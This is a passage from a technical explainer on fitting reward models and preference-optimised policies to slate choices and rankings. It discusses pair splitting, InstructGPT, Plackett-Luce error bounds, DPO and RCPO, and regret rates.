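This is K/2 times the first push. In large samples, precision depends on the pushes at the true weights, and multiplying them all by the same constant doesn't change it, so splitting loses no precision when all slates have the same size. When sizes differ, a slate of eight gets four times the multiplier of a slate of two. Multiplying each slate's pair loss by 2/K corrects this.

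When the rewards differ, the pushes are no longer proportional. Suppose a developer knows the relative sizes of the dinner rewards (1, 0.5, 0 and −1) and has to learn only the number θ that multiplies all four, whose true value is 1.

| Pick | Probability | Push on θ, full likelihood | Push on θ, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bean chilli | 47% | +0.45 | +0.70 |
| B: lentil soup | 29% | −0.05 | +0.15 |
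| C: roast chicken | 17% | −0.55 | −0.77 |
| D: remarks on prices | 6% | −1.55 | −3.72 |

Both columns average to zero, so both methods' estimates approach the true θ as the number of choices grows. But splitting gives too much weight to the rare choice of the remarks on prices, because it counts that choice as three separate unlikely wins. Its estimate is therefore noisier, and it needs about 7% more choices than the full likelihood to reach the same precision. If the true θ is 2, which doubles the gaps, it needs about 14% more.

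### Three pairs are not three observations

All the pairs from one choice share the same winner, so they also share any error in the labeler's estimate of it. If a labeler overestimates the chilli, that one error helps it beat all three other responses. With four equally good responses, a given response wins all three of its comparisons 25% of the time, but it would win three independent comparisons only 12.5% of the time.

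Software that treats the pairs as independent therefore overstates the certainty of its estimates. For single choices among K equally good responses, it overstates the information by a factor of K/2. A nominal 95% confidence interval then contains the true value about 83% of the time for slates of four and 67% for slates of eight.

One remedy is to use only pairs that have no response in common. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does this with rankings, so that the pairs from each ranking are independent. But a ranking of four equally good responses yields only two such pairs, which carry about half of the ranking's information. A developer can instead keep every pair and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between slates.

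### How InstructGPT used rankings

InstructGPT is the best-known example of pair splitting. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 training prompts would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

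The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so one pass could use the same response for up to eight updates. The researchers had already found that the model tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaging their losses:

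$$\ell=-\frac{1}{\binom K2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})\right)}$$

Validation accuracy improved greatly. Training also took less compute, since the model scores each response once and reuses the score in every pair. A slate of nine needs nine passes through the network instead of 36. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) also kept all the pairs for an instruction in one batch.

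In a cross-validation test, the reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the preferences of other labelers. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's preferences roughly as well as another labeler would.

Grouping the pairs and averaging them are separate decisions. Lambert explains that without the average, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss because they produce more pairs. But a ranking of nine contains more information than a ranking of four, and the average gives both the same weight. Suppose half the slates have four responses and half have nine, with nearly equal rewards within each slate. Averaging then requires about a third more slates than the most precise weighting of the slates' pair losses, while summing the pair losses requires only 6% more. These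 figures ignore overfitting, so they don't show that OpenAI chose badly, but a developer whose slates vary in length should test both.

### Rankings lose precision even when rewards are equal

According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), splitting a ranking loses its joint structure. The table illustrates this loss for four equally good responses, showing how strongly each place in the ranking pushes the weights towards the features of the response ranked there.

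| Place | Full likelihood (Plackett-Luce) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| Second | +0.42 | +0.5 |
| Third | −0.08 | −0.5 |
| Last | −1.08 | −1.5 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs spaces the places evenly, whereas the Plackett-Luce likelihood puts last place far below third. This is because Gumbel noise has a long right tail, so a mediocre response comes first by luck more often than a good one comes last. The squared correlation between the two columns is 0.94, which is the share of the precision that splitting keeps. To match the precision of the full likelihood, splitting therefore needs about 6% more rankings at K = 4 and 14% more at K = 9, approaching a third more for very long slates.

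Better weights recover much of this loss. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) weights each pair by one over the number of responses ranked below the winner. In the example with four equal responses, this raises the share of precision from 94% to 97%. In simulations with 1,024 items and slates of 128, where only the top few items in each slate were ranked, estimates from these weighted pairs were as accurate as those from the full likelihood, while equal weights gave less accurate estimates.

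Khetan and Oh are more concerned with feedback for which splitting it into pairs gives the wrong answer. Suppose people name their two favourite dinner suggestions without ordering them. Each answer puts four pairs in order, and in those pairs the chilli beats the chicken with odds of 3.45 to 1 instead of the correct 2.72 to 1. More data won't remove this error. Khetan and Oh rely on a proof by Azari Soufiani and colleagues that splitting is reliable only if it compares a response whose exact place is known with all the responses below it, and gives those comparisons equal weight. Single choices and full rankings meet this condition, but an unordered set of acceptable responses doesn't, because no response in it has a known exact place.

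### The first error bounds for ranked slates

Zhu and colleagues gave the first theory of this setting that runs from ranked slates to the quality of the trained policy. The reward is linear in d known features, the labeler ranks all K responses according to the Plackett-Luce model, and the data contain n ranked slates. The theory measures the error of the fitted weights by

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma}^2=\text{average over pairs in the data of }\left[(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)\cdot(\phi_j-\phi_k)\right]^2$$

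Here θ̂ is the fitted weights and θ* the true ones. The square root of this average is the typical error in the reward gap between two responses that a labeler saw together. If the data cover every direction in which weights can matter, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{pairs: }\;\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\qquad\quad \text{full: }\;\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

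C is a constant, and in both cases the error shrinks with the square root of the number of slates. γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. It is small when rewards can be far apart, because a nearly certain choice provides little information. For pairs, γ is 0.105 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and 0.0025 if they lie between −3 and 3. The second case needs about 1,800 times as many slates for the same guarantee, so the bounds show how the error scales but are of little use for planning a dataset.

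Taken literally, the bounds imply that the full likelihood is far worse. At K = 9, the factor K⁴ makes its bound 81 times as large, and its γ is smaller too. Zhu and colleagues think the factor is loose. The proof picks up one factor of K² when it bounds the noise in the gradient and another when it bounds the effect of that noise on the weights. They treat K as a small constant anyway, since people struggle to compare many items, and cite a recommendation to ask about no more than seven. Neither the full-likelihood bound nor the bound for pairs improves as the slate gets longer.

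The comparison reverses when n is large. Both estimates are then approximately normal around the true weights, and their variances are

$$\text{full: }\;\frac1n\,I^{-1}\qquad\qquad\text{pairs: }\;\frac1n\,H^{-1}\,G\,H^{-1}$$

I is the Fisher information in one ranking, H is the average curvature of the pair loss and G is the covariance of its gradient. If the pairs were independent, G would equal H and the second formula would simplify to H⁻¹/n, but they are dependent. By a classical theorem, maximizing the full likelihood gives the smallest variance of any estimator of this kind, so splitting the rankings into pairs can at best match that variance.

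In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues drew three features per response and the true weights from a normal distribution, and fitted between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both errors shrank as the data grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at K = 9, as the calculation for equal rewards would suggest. (These results are for data collected in advance; in online learning, where earlier choices determine the next slates, later work found that splitting can do better.)

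The theory gives a weaker guarantee for neural networks, whose rewards aren't linear in their parameters, because the error bound contains a term that remains even with unlimited data. Zhu and colleagues do prove that the true reward function still minimises the expected pair loss, provided that the network can represent it, an assumption called realizability. This is because the expected loss for each pair is a fixed amount plus the KL divergence between the true and fitted win probabilities, which is zero when they match.

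### Later results on precision and computing time

*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) extends the theory to slates of different sizes and to items that appear unequally often. Han and Xu give each item its own reward instead of computing rewards from features, and prove that all the likelihood-based estimates become accurate and approximately normal as the data grow. The table comes from simulations with 200 items and about 5,800 slates of three to six items, with true rewards between −0.5 and 0.5.

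| Data and method | Standard deviation of a fitted reward | Seconds to compute the standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice, full likelihood | 0.220 | 0.6 |
| Top two, full likelihood | 0.159 | 1.8 |
| Full ranking, pairs | 0.131 | 0.9 |
| Full ranking, full likelihood | 0.124 | 47.7 |

Splitting the rankings would require about 12% more data to match the full likelihood. In another simulation, where every slate had five items, the figure was about 10%, close to the 9% calculated for equal rewards. Confidence intervals from the split data contained the true reward 95% of the time, as they should, because Han and Xu's variance formula accounts for the dependence within each slate.

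The long computing time in the last row is for the standard deviations only. Under the full likelihood, the formula for them averages over every possible order of each slate. Han and Xu used splitting to analyze 6,328 Hong Kong horse races with up to 14 runners, because 14 horses can finish in 87 billion orders. They also show why ignoring the dependence between pairs does not harm the estimates. The split fit chooses rewards that make each horse's expected average place equal its actual average place, which is a sensible target whether or not the pairs are independent.

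Both methods require a language model to score each response once, and the remaining arithmetic is trivial by comparison, so a developer with complete rankings has no computational reason to split them. A better reason is doubt about the Plackett-Luce model. In the earlier example with near-copies, splitting full rankings gave the right reward gap and the full likelihood didn't. When slates contain similar responses, that protection seems worth losing 5% to 15% in precision.

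### How a good fit can produce a bad policy

The error bounds cover only reward gaps between responses that labelers compared. A policy may choose other responses, and Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which it performs very badly as a result. One prompt has four possible responses, described by two features with true weights of −1 and 0.1. A third feature, which no response has, makes the weights sum to zero. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3.

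| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons | Fitted reward after an unlucky result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | n − 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1 | n | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so their many comparisons determine its weight accurately. The only evidence about the first feature is a single comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is worse than response 3 but has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. When it wins, the fitted first weight is positive and as large as the theory's limit on the weights allows, about 1.36. A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, then gives response 1 instead of response 4 and loses 1 unit of reward.

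More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 can't prevent this, so the expected loss never falls below 0.27 (the theorem states a weaker lower bound of 0.1). The error measure still goes to zero, because the badly estimated gap affects only one of the n pairs that labelers saw. That gap contributes about 0.11 to the error with 500 comparisons and 0.01 with 50,000.

The example has poor coverage, meaning that the data represent some of the responses the policy may choose badly. Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. Instead of trusting the fitted weights, the developer considers every set of weights within the error bound of them and judges each policy by its lowest expected reward over that set. For a policy with average features φ_π, this pessimistic value is

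$$\hat\theta\cdot(\phi_\pi-v)\;-\;f\,\left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi_\pi-v)\right\|$$

where f is the error bound, Σ is the average over pairs of the matrix (φ_j − φ_k)(φ_j − φ_k)ᵀ, and v is the features of a reference response. The second term is a penalty that grows when the policy relies on features that rarely differ within the observed pairs. The reference is necessary because choices identify only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data.

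In the example, if response 3 is the reference, its pessimistic value is 0. With high probability, the set of plausible weights contains the true ones, in which case a response's pessimistic value can't exceed its true reward. The pessimistic values of responses 1 and 2 are then at most −0.9 and −1, even after the unlucky comparison. The policy therefore chooses response 3 or 4, which limits the loss to 0.1, and it settles on response 4 as data about the second feature accumulate. Zhu and colleagues simulated this with 10 to 500 comparisons, running each size 100 times. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero, while the ordinary policy continued to perform badly.

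The general proof uses the same idea. If the true weights are in the set, the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the best policy's pessimistic value. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the best policy's true and pessimistic values. This difference is small if the data cover the best policy's features, even if they cover everything else poorly. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

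Nobody can apply this procedure directly to a large neural network because the set of plausible weights has no simple description. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy acts as a rough form of pessimism. The penalty depends on how often the reference policy gives a response, which indicates how well the comparison data cover that response only if labelers judged samples from a similar policy. OpenAI largely met this condition with InstructGPT because most of the comparisons were between responses from its supervised models, and the penalty kept the trained policy close to a supervised model.

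The condition fails in the four-response example. Suppose the reference policy gives each response 25% of the time and β = 1. After the unlucky comparison, the trained policy gives response 1 or 2 about 80% of the time, up from 50%. The penalty stops the policy from choosing them every time, but it applies in the same way to response 4, whose reward can be predicted well from the data.

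## Training a language model directly on slate choices

Learning a policy through a reward model takes two rounds of training, and the second uses reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to people's choices. DPO is usually applied to pairs, but its derivation holds for a slate of any size under the multinomial logit model.

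### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

The argument starts from the best policy for the penalised objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the sum, over every possible response to the prompt, of the reference probability times exp(r/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

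The same substitution proves that no other policy does better. If we replace the reward in the objective with this expression, the value of any policy π becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy gives them 73% and 27% of the time. The logarithms of 0.73/0.5 and 0.27/0.5 are 0.38 and −0.62, and adding log Z, which is 0.62, to each recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

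Z is easy to compute when there are only two possible responses. But a real language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 fragments each, which is too many terms to add up.

### Why the prompt term cancels

All the responses on a slate answer the same prompt, so their rewards all contain the same β log Z(x). A shared constant doesn't affect choices, so the term drops out. With s_j for the part of the reward that remains,

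$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(s_i+\beta\log Z(x))}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j+\beta\log Z(x))}=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j)},\qquad s_j=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues call s_j the implicit reward. A developer can compute it by running the policy and the reference policy on the same text.

The substitution doesn't restrict which preferences a sufficiently flexible policy can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response positive probability, any reward function becomes an implicit reward after adding, for each prompt, the one constant that makes Z equal to 1. These constants don't affect choice probabilities, so they couldn't have been identified from choices in the first place.

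Z no longer cancels if the slate has a "none of these" option with a fixed reward of 0. The probability of that option is 1/(1 + Z^β Σexp(s_j)), which still contains Z. A developer who collects such answers has to estimate Z or go back to a separate reward model.

### The loss for a slate

Putting implicit rewards into the usual logit loss gives the loss for a single choice of response i:

$$\ell=\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j)-s_i$$

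For a top-m ranking, the loss adds one such term for each place. If σ lists the ranked responses in order and then the others in any order,

$$\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(s_{\sigma(j)})-s_{\sigma(k)}\right]$$

With K = 2 and m = 1, both reduce to log(1 + exp(s_loser − s_winner)), which is the DPO loss.

Rafailov and colleagues gave the full-ranking version in an appendix, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) derives the single-choice version by summing the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all rankings that start with the chosen item. *STAIF* (2026) uses the single-choice version to train models to follow complex instructions.

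Suppose a policy partway through training has these log-probabilities for three dinner suggestions, and β = 0.1:

| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward | Probability of a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean chilli | −60 | −55 | 5 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Lentil soup | −25 | −27 | −2 | −0.2 | 28% |
| Roast chicken | −40 | −47 | −7 | −0.7 | 17% |

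If the person picks the soup, the loss is −log 0.276, or 1.29. At the start of training, when the policy equalled the reference policy, the loss was log 3, or 1.10, so training has lowered the probability the model gives this choice. If the person also ranks the chilli second, the loss rises by 0.26 to 1.55. On a slate with only the soup and the chicken, picking the soup would give a DPO loss of 0.47.

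The soup is by far the most probable of the three texts under the policy, mostly because it is short. Its implicit reward is still lower than the chilli's, because that reward measures how far training has moved each text's probability from its starting point. If someone picks the soup, the loss pushes its log-probability up and the other two down, pushing the chilli more than three times as hard as the chicken.

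Lowering all three log-probabilities by 10 would leave the loss at 1.29. Because the loss depends only on relative changes, the chosen response can become less probable during training, and the lost probability can go to responses that nobody has judged. Chen and colleagues found that the implicit reward of chosen items rose more, and more steadily, when each was trained against several alternatives instead of one.

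Skipping the reward model also makes the result of training depend on what the policy can represent. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO and two-stage training reach the same policy if some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the true rewards. If none does, the policy DPO learns depends on how often each pair appears in the data. DPO can then reverse a preference or leave the policy with a lower average reward than it started with, which two-stage training with an accurate reward model can't do. This analysis covers pairs, but the slate loss has the same weakness because its minimum also depends on how often each slate appears.

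When people choose a set of k acceptable responses, the likelihood needs an approximation, because the Plackett-Luce probability that those responses occupy the top k places is a sum over all k! orders. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) replaces this sum with the probability of drawing each of the k responses once in k independent logit choices from the whole slate. This is never larger than the exact probability, and for k = 1 it gives the single-choice loss. However, the approximation makes rewards look too similar. If people always name their two favourites from the original dinner slate, it puts the odds of the chilli over the chicken at 1.93 to 1 instead of the correct 2.72 to 1, whereas splitting the same answers into pairs gave 3.45 to 1.

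### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng generalised this substitution in Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), first posted in October 2025. A developer picks a choice model, replaces its rewards with ones computed from the policy, and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. In the choice model, the prompt and slate may affect choices only through the responses' rewards, and the likelihood must have gradients simple enough for training. DPO is the Bradley-Terry case. SimPO also fits this framework, but its reward is the average log-probability per word fragment, with no reference policy.

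Besides the logit model, Tang and Feng used a model that ignores the size of rewards and looks only at their order. A Mallows model starts from a central ranking of all the items and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. A number φ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the probability falls. For most measures of distance, finding the probability that an item comes first on a slate means summing over every possible ranking. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, introduced a distance called the reverse major index (RMJ) that avoids the sum. If d responses on the slate have a higher place than response i in the central ranking, then

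$$P(i)=\frac{\phi^{\,d}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{K-1}}$$

With φ = 0.5, the Mallows-RMJ model predicts that people pick the four dinner suggestions 53%, 27%, 13% and 7% of the time. A logit model with evenly spaced rewards gives the same probabilities on this slate, but the two models can differ when the slate changes. Removing the soup moves the chicken from third place to second, and the odds of the chilli over the chicken drop from 4:1 to 2:1. The Mallows-RMJ model therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On a slate of two, it predicts that people pick the better response 67% of the time, whether that response is slightly better or far better.

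Abandoning constant odds doesn't solve the problem of near-copies. In the example where people pick B half the time and A and its copy a quarter of the time each, the best Mallows-RMJ fit ranks B first, with φ at about 0.68. B would then beat A in 59% of direct comparisons, compared with 67% under the logit fit and a true rate of 50%.

For a single choice, the Mallows-RMJ loss is −log φ times the number of responses with a higher implicit reward than the chosen one, plus a constant. In the slate of three above, that number is 1, because only the chilli outscores the soup. Small changes in the policy usually leave such a count unchanged, so it gives training no direction. Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth approximation:

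$$\ell=-\log\phi(x)\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+\exp(s_i-s_j)}$$

The sum for the slate of three is 0.67 + 0.38 = 1.05. For a top-two ranking of five responses, the loss compares the winner with the runner-up at four times the normal weight, and the runner-up with each of the other three responses.

The value of φ for each prompt comes from the language model's uncertainty about its next word. Lower uncertainty gives the prompt a smaller φ and therefore a larger weight. This uncertainty is only a stand-in for how much labelers would disagree, since a model can be confident about a question that people disagree about.

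The smoothed loss pushes the policy much less than the logit loss does when a choice is very surprising. If the policy scores the loser of a pair 4 higher than the winner, the logit loss pushes against the gap at 98% of its maximum strength. The Mallows-RMJ push, before the weight for φ, is 0.018, compared with 0.25 when the two scores are equal. A wrong label therefore does little damage once the policy is confident, but the policy also learns little from a correct label that strongly contradicts it. Tang and Feng suggest that this kind of robustness to noise may explain the model's good scores.

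### The experiment and its scores

Tang and Feng (ICLR 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection covering conversation, writing, coding and factual questions. The model being trained wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored and ranked them. Single-choice training used the slate of five and its top-ranked response, and top-two training also used the second-ranked response. Pairwise training used only the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses.

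The trained models were compared on two benchmarks where a language model judges which of two answers is better. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and compares the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. It reports a plain win rate and one that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4. GPT-4.1-mini judged both benchmarks, and GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard a second time. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

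| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, plain | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| DPO, best and worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| SimPO, best and worst | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best and worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Logit, single choice | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
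| Mallows-RMJ, single choice | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
| Logit, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

Tang and Feng conclude that RCPO consistently beats competitive baselines. They count DPO and SimPO as RCPO methods, so the strongest baseline outside RCPO is IPO. Their best new method, Mallows-RMJ with top-two rankings, beats IPO by 4 points on the length-controlled measure and by 19.5 points on the measure without length control. It beats DPO, which most developers would regard as the natural baseline, by 0.7 and 12.8 points on the same measures.

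The single-choice logit model gained 8 points over DPO on the plain win rate but 0.1 after the correction for length, which suggests that the new methods mostly taught the model to write longer answers. The gains over DPO on Arena-Hard mostly disappear when GPT-5-mini is the judge. The five new methods score between 24.9% and 27.4%, compared with 25.9% for DPO, and the 95% confidence intervals are about ±1.5 points.

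On Gemma-2-9B-it, the top-two Mallows-RMJ method led DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval before length correction and trailed it by 2.4 points after. On Arena-Hard, it led DPO by 1 point with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and by 1.6 points with GPT-5-mini.

### Choice model, feedback or more data

Switching from DPO to the single-choice logit loss also changes the training data and the training time. The logit loss uses five responses per prompt instead of two, and training takes 3.5 hours instead of 1.5. Its slate includes responses nearly as good as the winner, while DPO compares the winner only with the worst response. Any of these differences could have produced the higher plain win rate.

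Tang and Feng also report that their top-two method matched full-data DPO with about 40% of the training data. But their method uses five responses per prompt and DPO uses two, so it used fewer prompts and about the same number of responses.

The clearest test of whether richer feedback helps is the comparison between single choices and top-two rankings, since both use the same slates. Adding the runner-up made no real difference under the logit model, where two of the four scores fell by less than half a point, one fell by 1.2 points and one rose by 0.2. Under Mallows-RMJ, all four scores rose, by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

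The fairest comparison of the choice models is between DPO and Mallows-RMJ on the same pairs. Mallows-RMJ scored 8.5 points higher than DPO on the plain AlpacaEval measure but 1.9 points lower after the length correction. The two losses also differ in how they weight prompts and treat surprising labels, so the result doesn't show that either choice model describes choices better.

To separate the effect of the slate loss from that of the extra responses, a developer could split each single choice into four pairs, matching the winner with each of the other responses. Tang and Feng instead split the full ranking into all ten pairs and trained DPO on those. This version scored worse than ordinary DPO on both benchmarks and took 11.5 hours to train. The long training time suggests that the model processed each response once for every pair it was in. InstructGPT's developers avoided this repetition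 by keeping each prompt's pairs together. Overfitting of the kind InstructGPT's developers saw may also explain the low scores.

Chen and colleagues ran the missing comparison on recommendations. They trained a language model to predict the next song, film or book a user would choose, given the user's history. The chosen items were users' actual choices, but the alternatives were drawn at random from the catalogue. The table shows how often the model recommended the item the user chose.

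| Training data and loss | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alternative, DPO | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| Three alternatives, split into pairs | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
| Three alternatives, slate loss | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement on Goodreads came from the extra alternatives, and about half did on LastFM. The slate loss clearly beat splitting only on MovieLens, where its lead is probably three users out of 95, since the language models' scores there are all multiples of 1/95. The slate loss does take less compute, because it needs four passes through the model per choice instead of six.

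### Labels from a reward model

The Skywork model, not people, made the choices in Tang and Feng's training data. It gives a text the same score every time, so its choices contain none of the random error that the logit and Mallows-RMJ models describe. With enough of these choices and a perfectly flexible policy, the best-fitting temperature and φ would both be zero. The experiment compares ways of training a policy to reproduce the Skywork model's ranking, so its scores are not evidence about whether the logit or Mallows-RMJ model better describes human choice.

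Near-copies split the votes of people who disagree. A single scorer also can't reproduce this effect, because it always picks the version it scores higher. Five samples from the same language model are likely to include near-copies, so the single-choice logit loss could do worse with human labelers than it did here.

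## When the best response can be learned, and from how many choices

A developer can use people's choices to predict which response they will pick, to recover the policy that the true rewards would produce under the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy, or to find the best response to each prompt. These three goals need different amounts of data.

Suppose a model fitted to the dinner choices estimates every reward gap at half its true size, so the four rewards are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5 instead of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. The reference policy gives each suggestion 25% of the time, and β = 0.5.

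| Goal | Under the true rewards | Under the fitted rewards | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict choices | People pick the chilli 47% of the time | 36% | 0.043 in expected log loss |
| Recover the regularised policy | The policy gives the chilli 66% of the time | 47% | 0.060 in reward minus penalty |
| Find the best response | The chilli | The chilli | 0 |

A fit can also do well on the first two goals and fail on the third. If the true rewards of the chilli and the soup were 1 and 0.99 and the fit swapped them, its predictions would be almost perfect, but the soup would wrongly come out as the best response, with a true reward 0.01 below the chilli's.

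Researchers call such shortfalls regret. Kang calls the regret in the last row temperature-zero regret, because a policy gives only its highest-scoring response as β approaches zero. It suits a developer who has a language model write several answers and uses the reward model to select one. The middle row shows KL-regularised regret, which equals β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the ideal one. It suits a developer whose users see random samples from the trained policy.

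### Finding a winner and measuring its lead

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the estimate of that 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and there is about a 2% chance that A has won fewer than half. Increasing the number of comparisons to 400 only halves the standard error, but it cuts the chance that A has won fewer than half to about 0.002%.

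KL-regularised regret depends on the size of the estimated gap. When the error in that estimate is small, regret is proportional to its square, so regret falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves this rate for greedy training, which optimises the current fitted reward with the usual KL penalty, without pessimism or a bonus for exploring uncertain responses. The proof relies on the penalty, which keeps every candidate policy's probabilities within a fixed factor of the reference policy's. In experiments, greedy training did about as well as more elaborate methods.

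Temperature-zero regret depends only on which response comes first, and Kang proves much faster rates for it.

| | KL-regularised regret | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after n choices collected in advance | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to exp(−cn) |
| Choices needed for a regret of ε | Proportional to 1/ε | Proportional to log(1/ε) |
| Total regret over T rounds of online learning | Proportional to log T | Below a fixed limit |

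Reducing KL-regularised regret from 0.01 to 0.001 takes ten times as many choices, whereas each tenfold reduction in temperature-zero regret takes a fixed number of additional choices.

### Kang's premises and proof

In the offline version of the problem, each observation consists of a random prompt, a slate of K independent samples from the reference policy, and a single choice. The developer fits the reward by minimising the logit loss exactly. The theorem has three premises:

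- Choices follow the multinomial logit model, and the true reward is in the class of rewards that the developer can fit.
- The class is compact. This implies that all its rewards lie between some −B and B and that, for any desired precision, a finite number of rewards in the class come that close to all the others.
- Under every reward in the class, the best response to every prompt leads all the others by at least Δ. This is the margin condition.

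The proof uses the margin to reduce the problem to a finite one. If two rewards differ by less than Δ/2 on every response, they have the same best response, because switching from one to the other changes the best response's lead over any other by less than Δ. Every reward in the class is within that distance of at least one of a finite set of rewards, so the class contains only a finite number of rules for choosing the best response. The developer has to pick the right one.

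Next comes identification. As with the pair loss, the excess expected loss of a wrong reward is the average KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities. If the excess is zero, the two sets of probabilities agree, and so do the reward differences. (Kang removes the arbitrary constant by making the rewards for each prompt average zero under the reference policy.)

Any reward that leads to a wrong best response therefore has a positive excess loss. A continuous quantity that is positive everywhere on a compact set has a positive minimum, so there is some g > 0 such that every reward with positive regret has an expected loss at least g above that of the true reward.

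The last step is concentration. The loss on one choice lies between 0 and log K + 2B, so its average over many choices is unlikely to be far from its expectation. The developer selects a wrong reward only if that reward fits the data at least as well as the true one. For this to happen, the average loss of one of the two must be at least g/2 away from its expectation. Bounding the chance of such a deviation across the whole class gives

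$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;2\,\Delta_{\max}\,N\,e^{-cn},\qquad c=\frac{g^2}{128\,(\log K+2B)^2}$$

Here Δ_max is the largest possible loss from a wrong response, and N is the number of rewards needed for every reward in the class to be within g/32 of one of them. Solving for n gives (1/c) log(2Δ_max N/ε) choices for a regret of at most ε.

The proof establishes that g is positive but not how large it is. If g were 0.01, with B = 1 and K = 2, each tenfold reduction in the bound would take about 21 million choices. The theorem therefore describes how regret shrinks, but a developer can't use it to plan a dataset.

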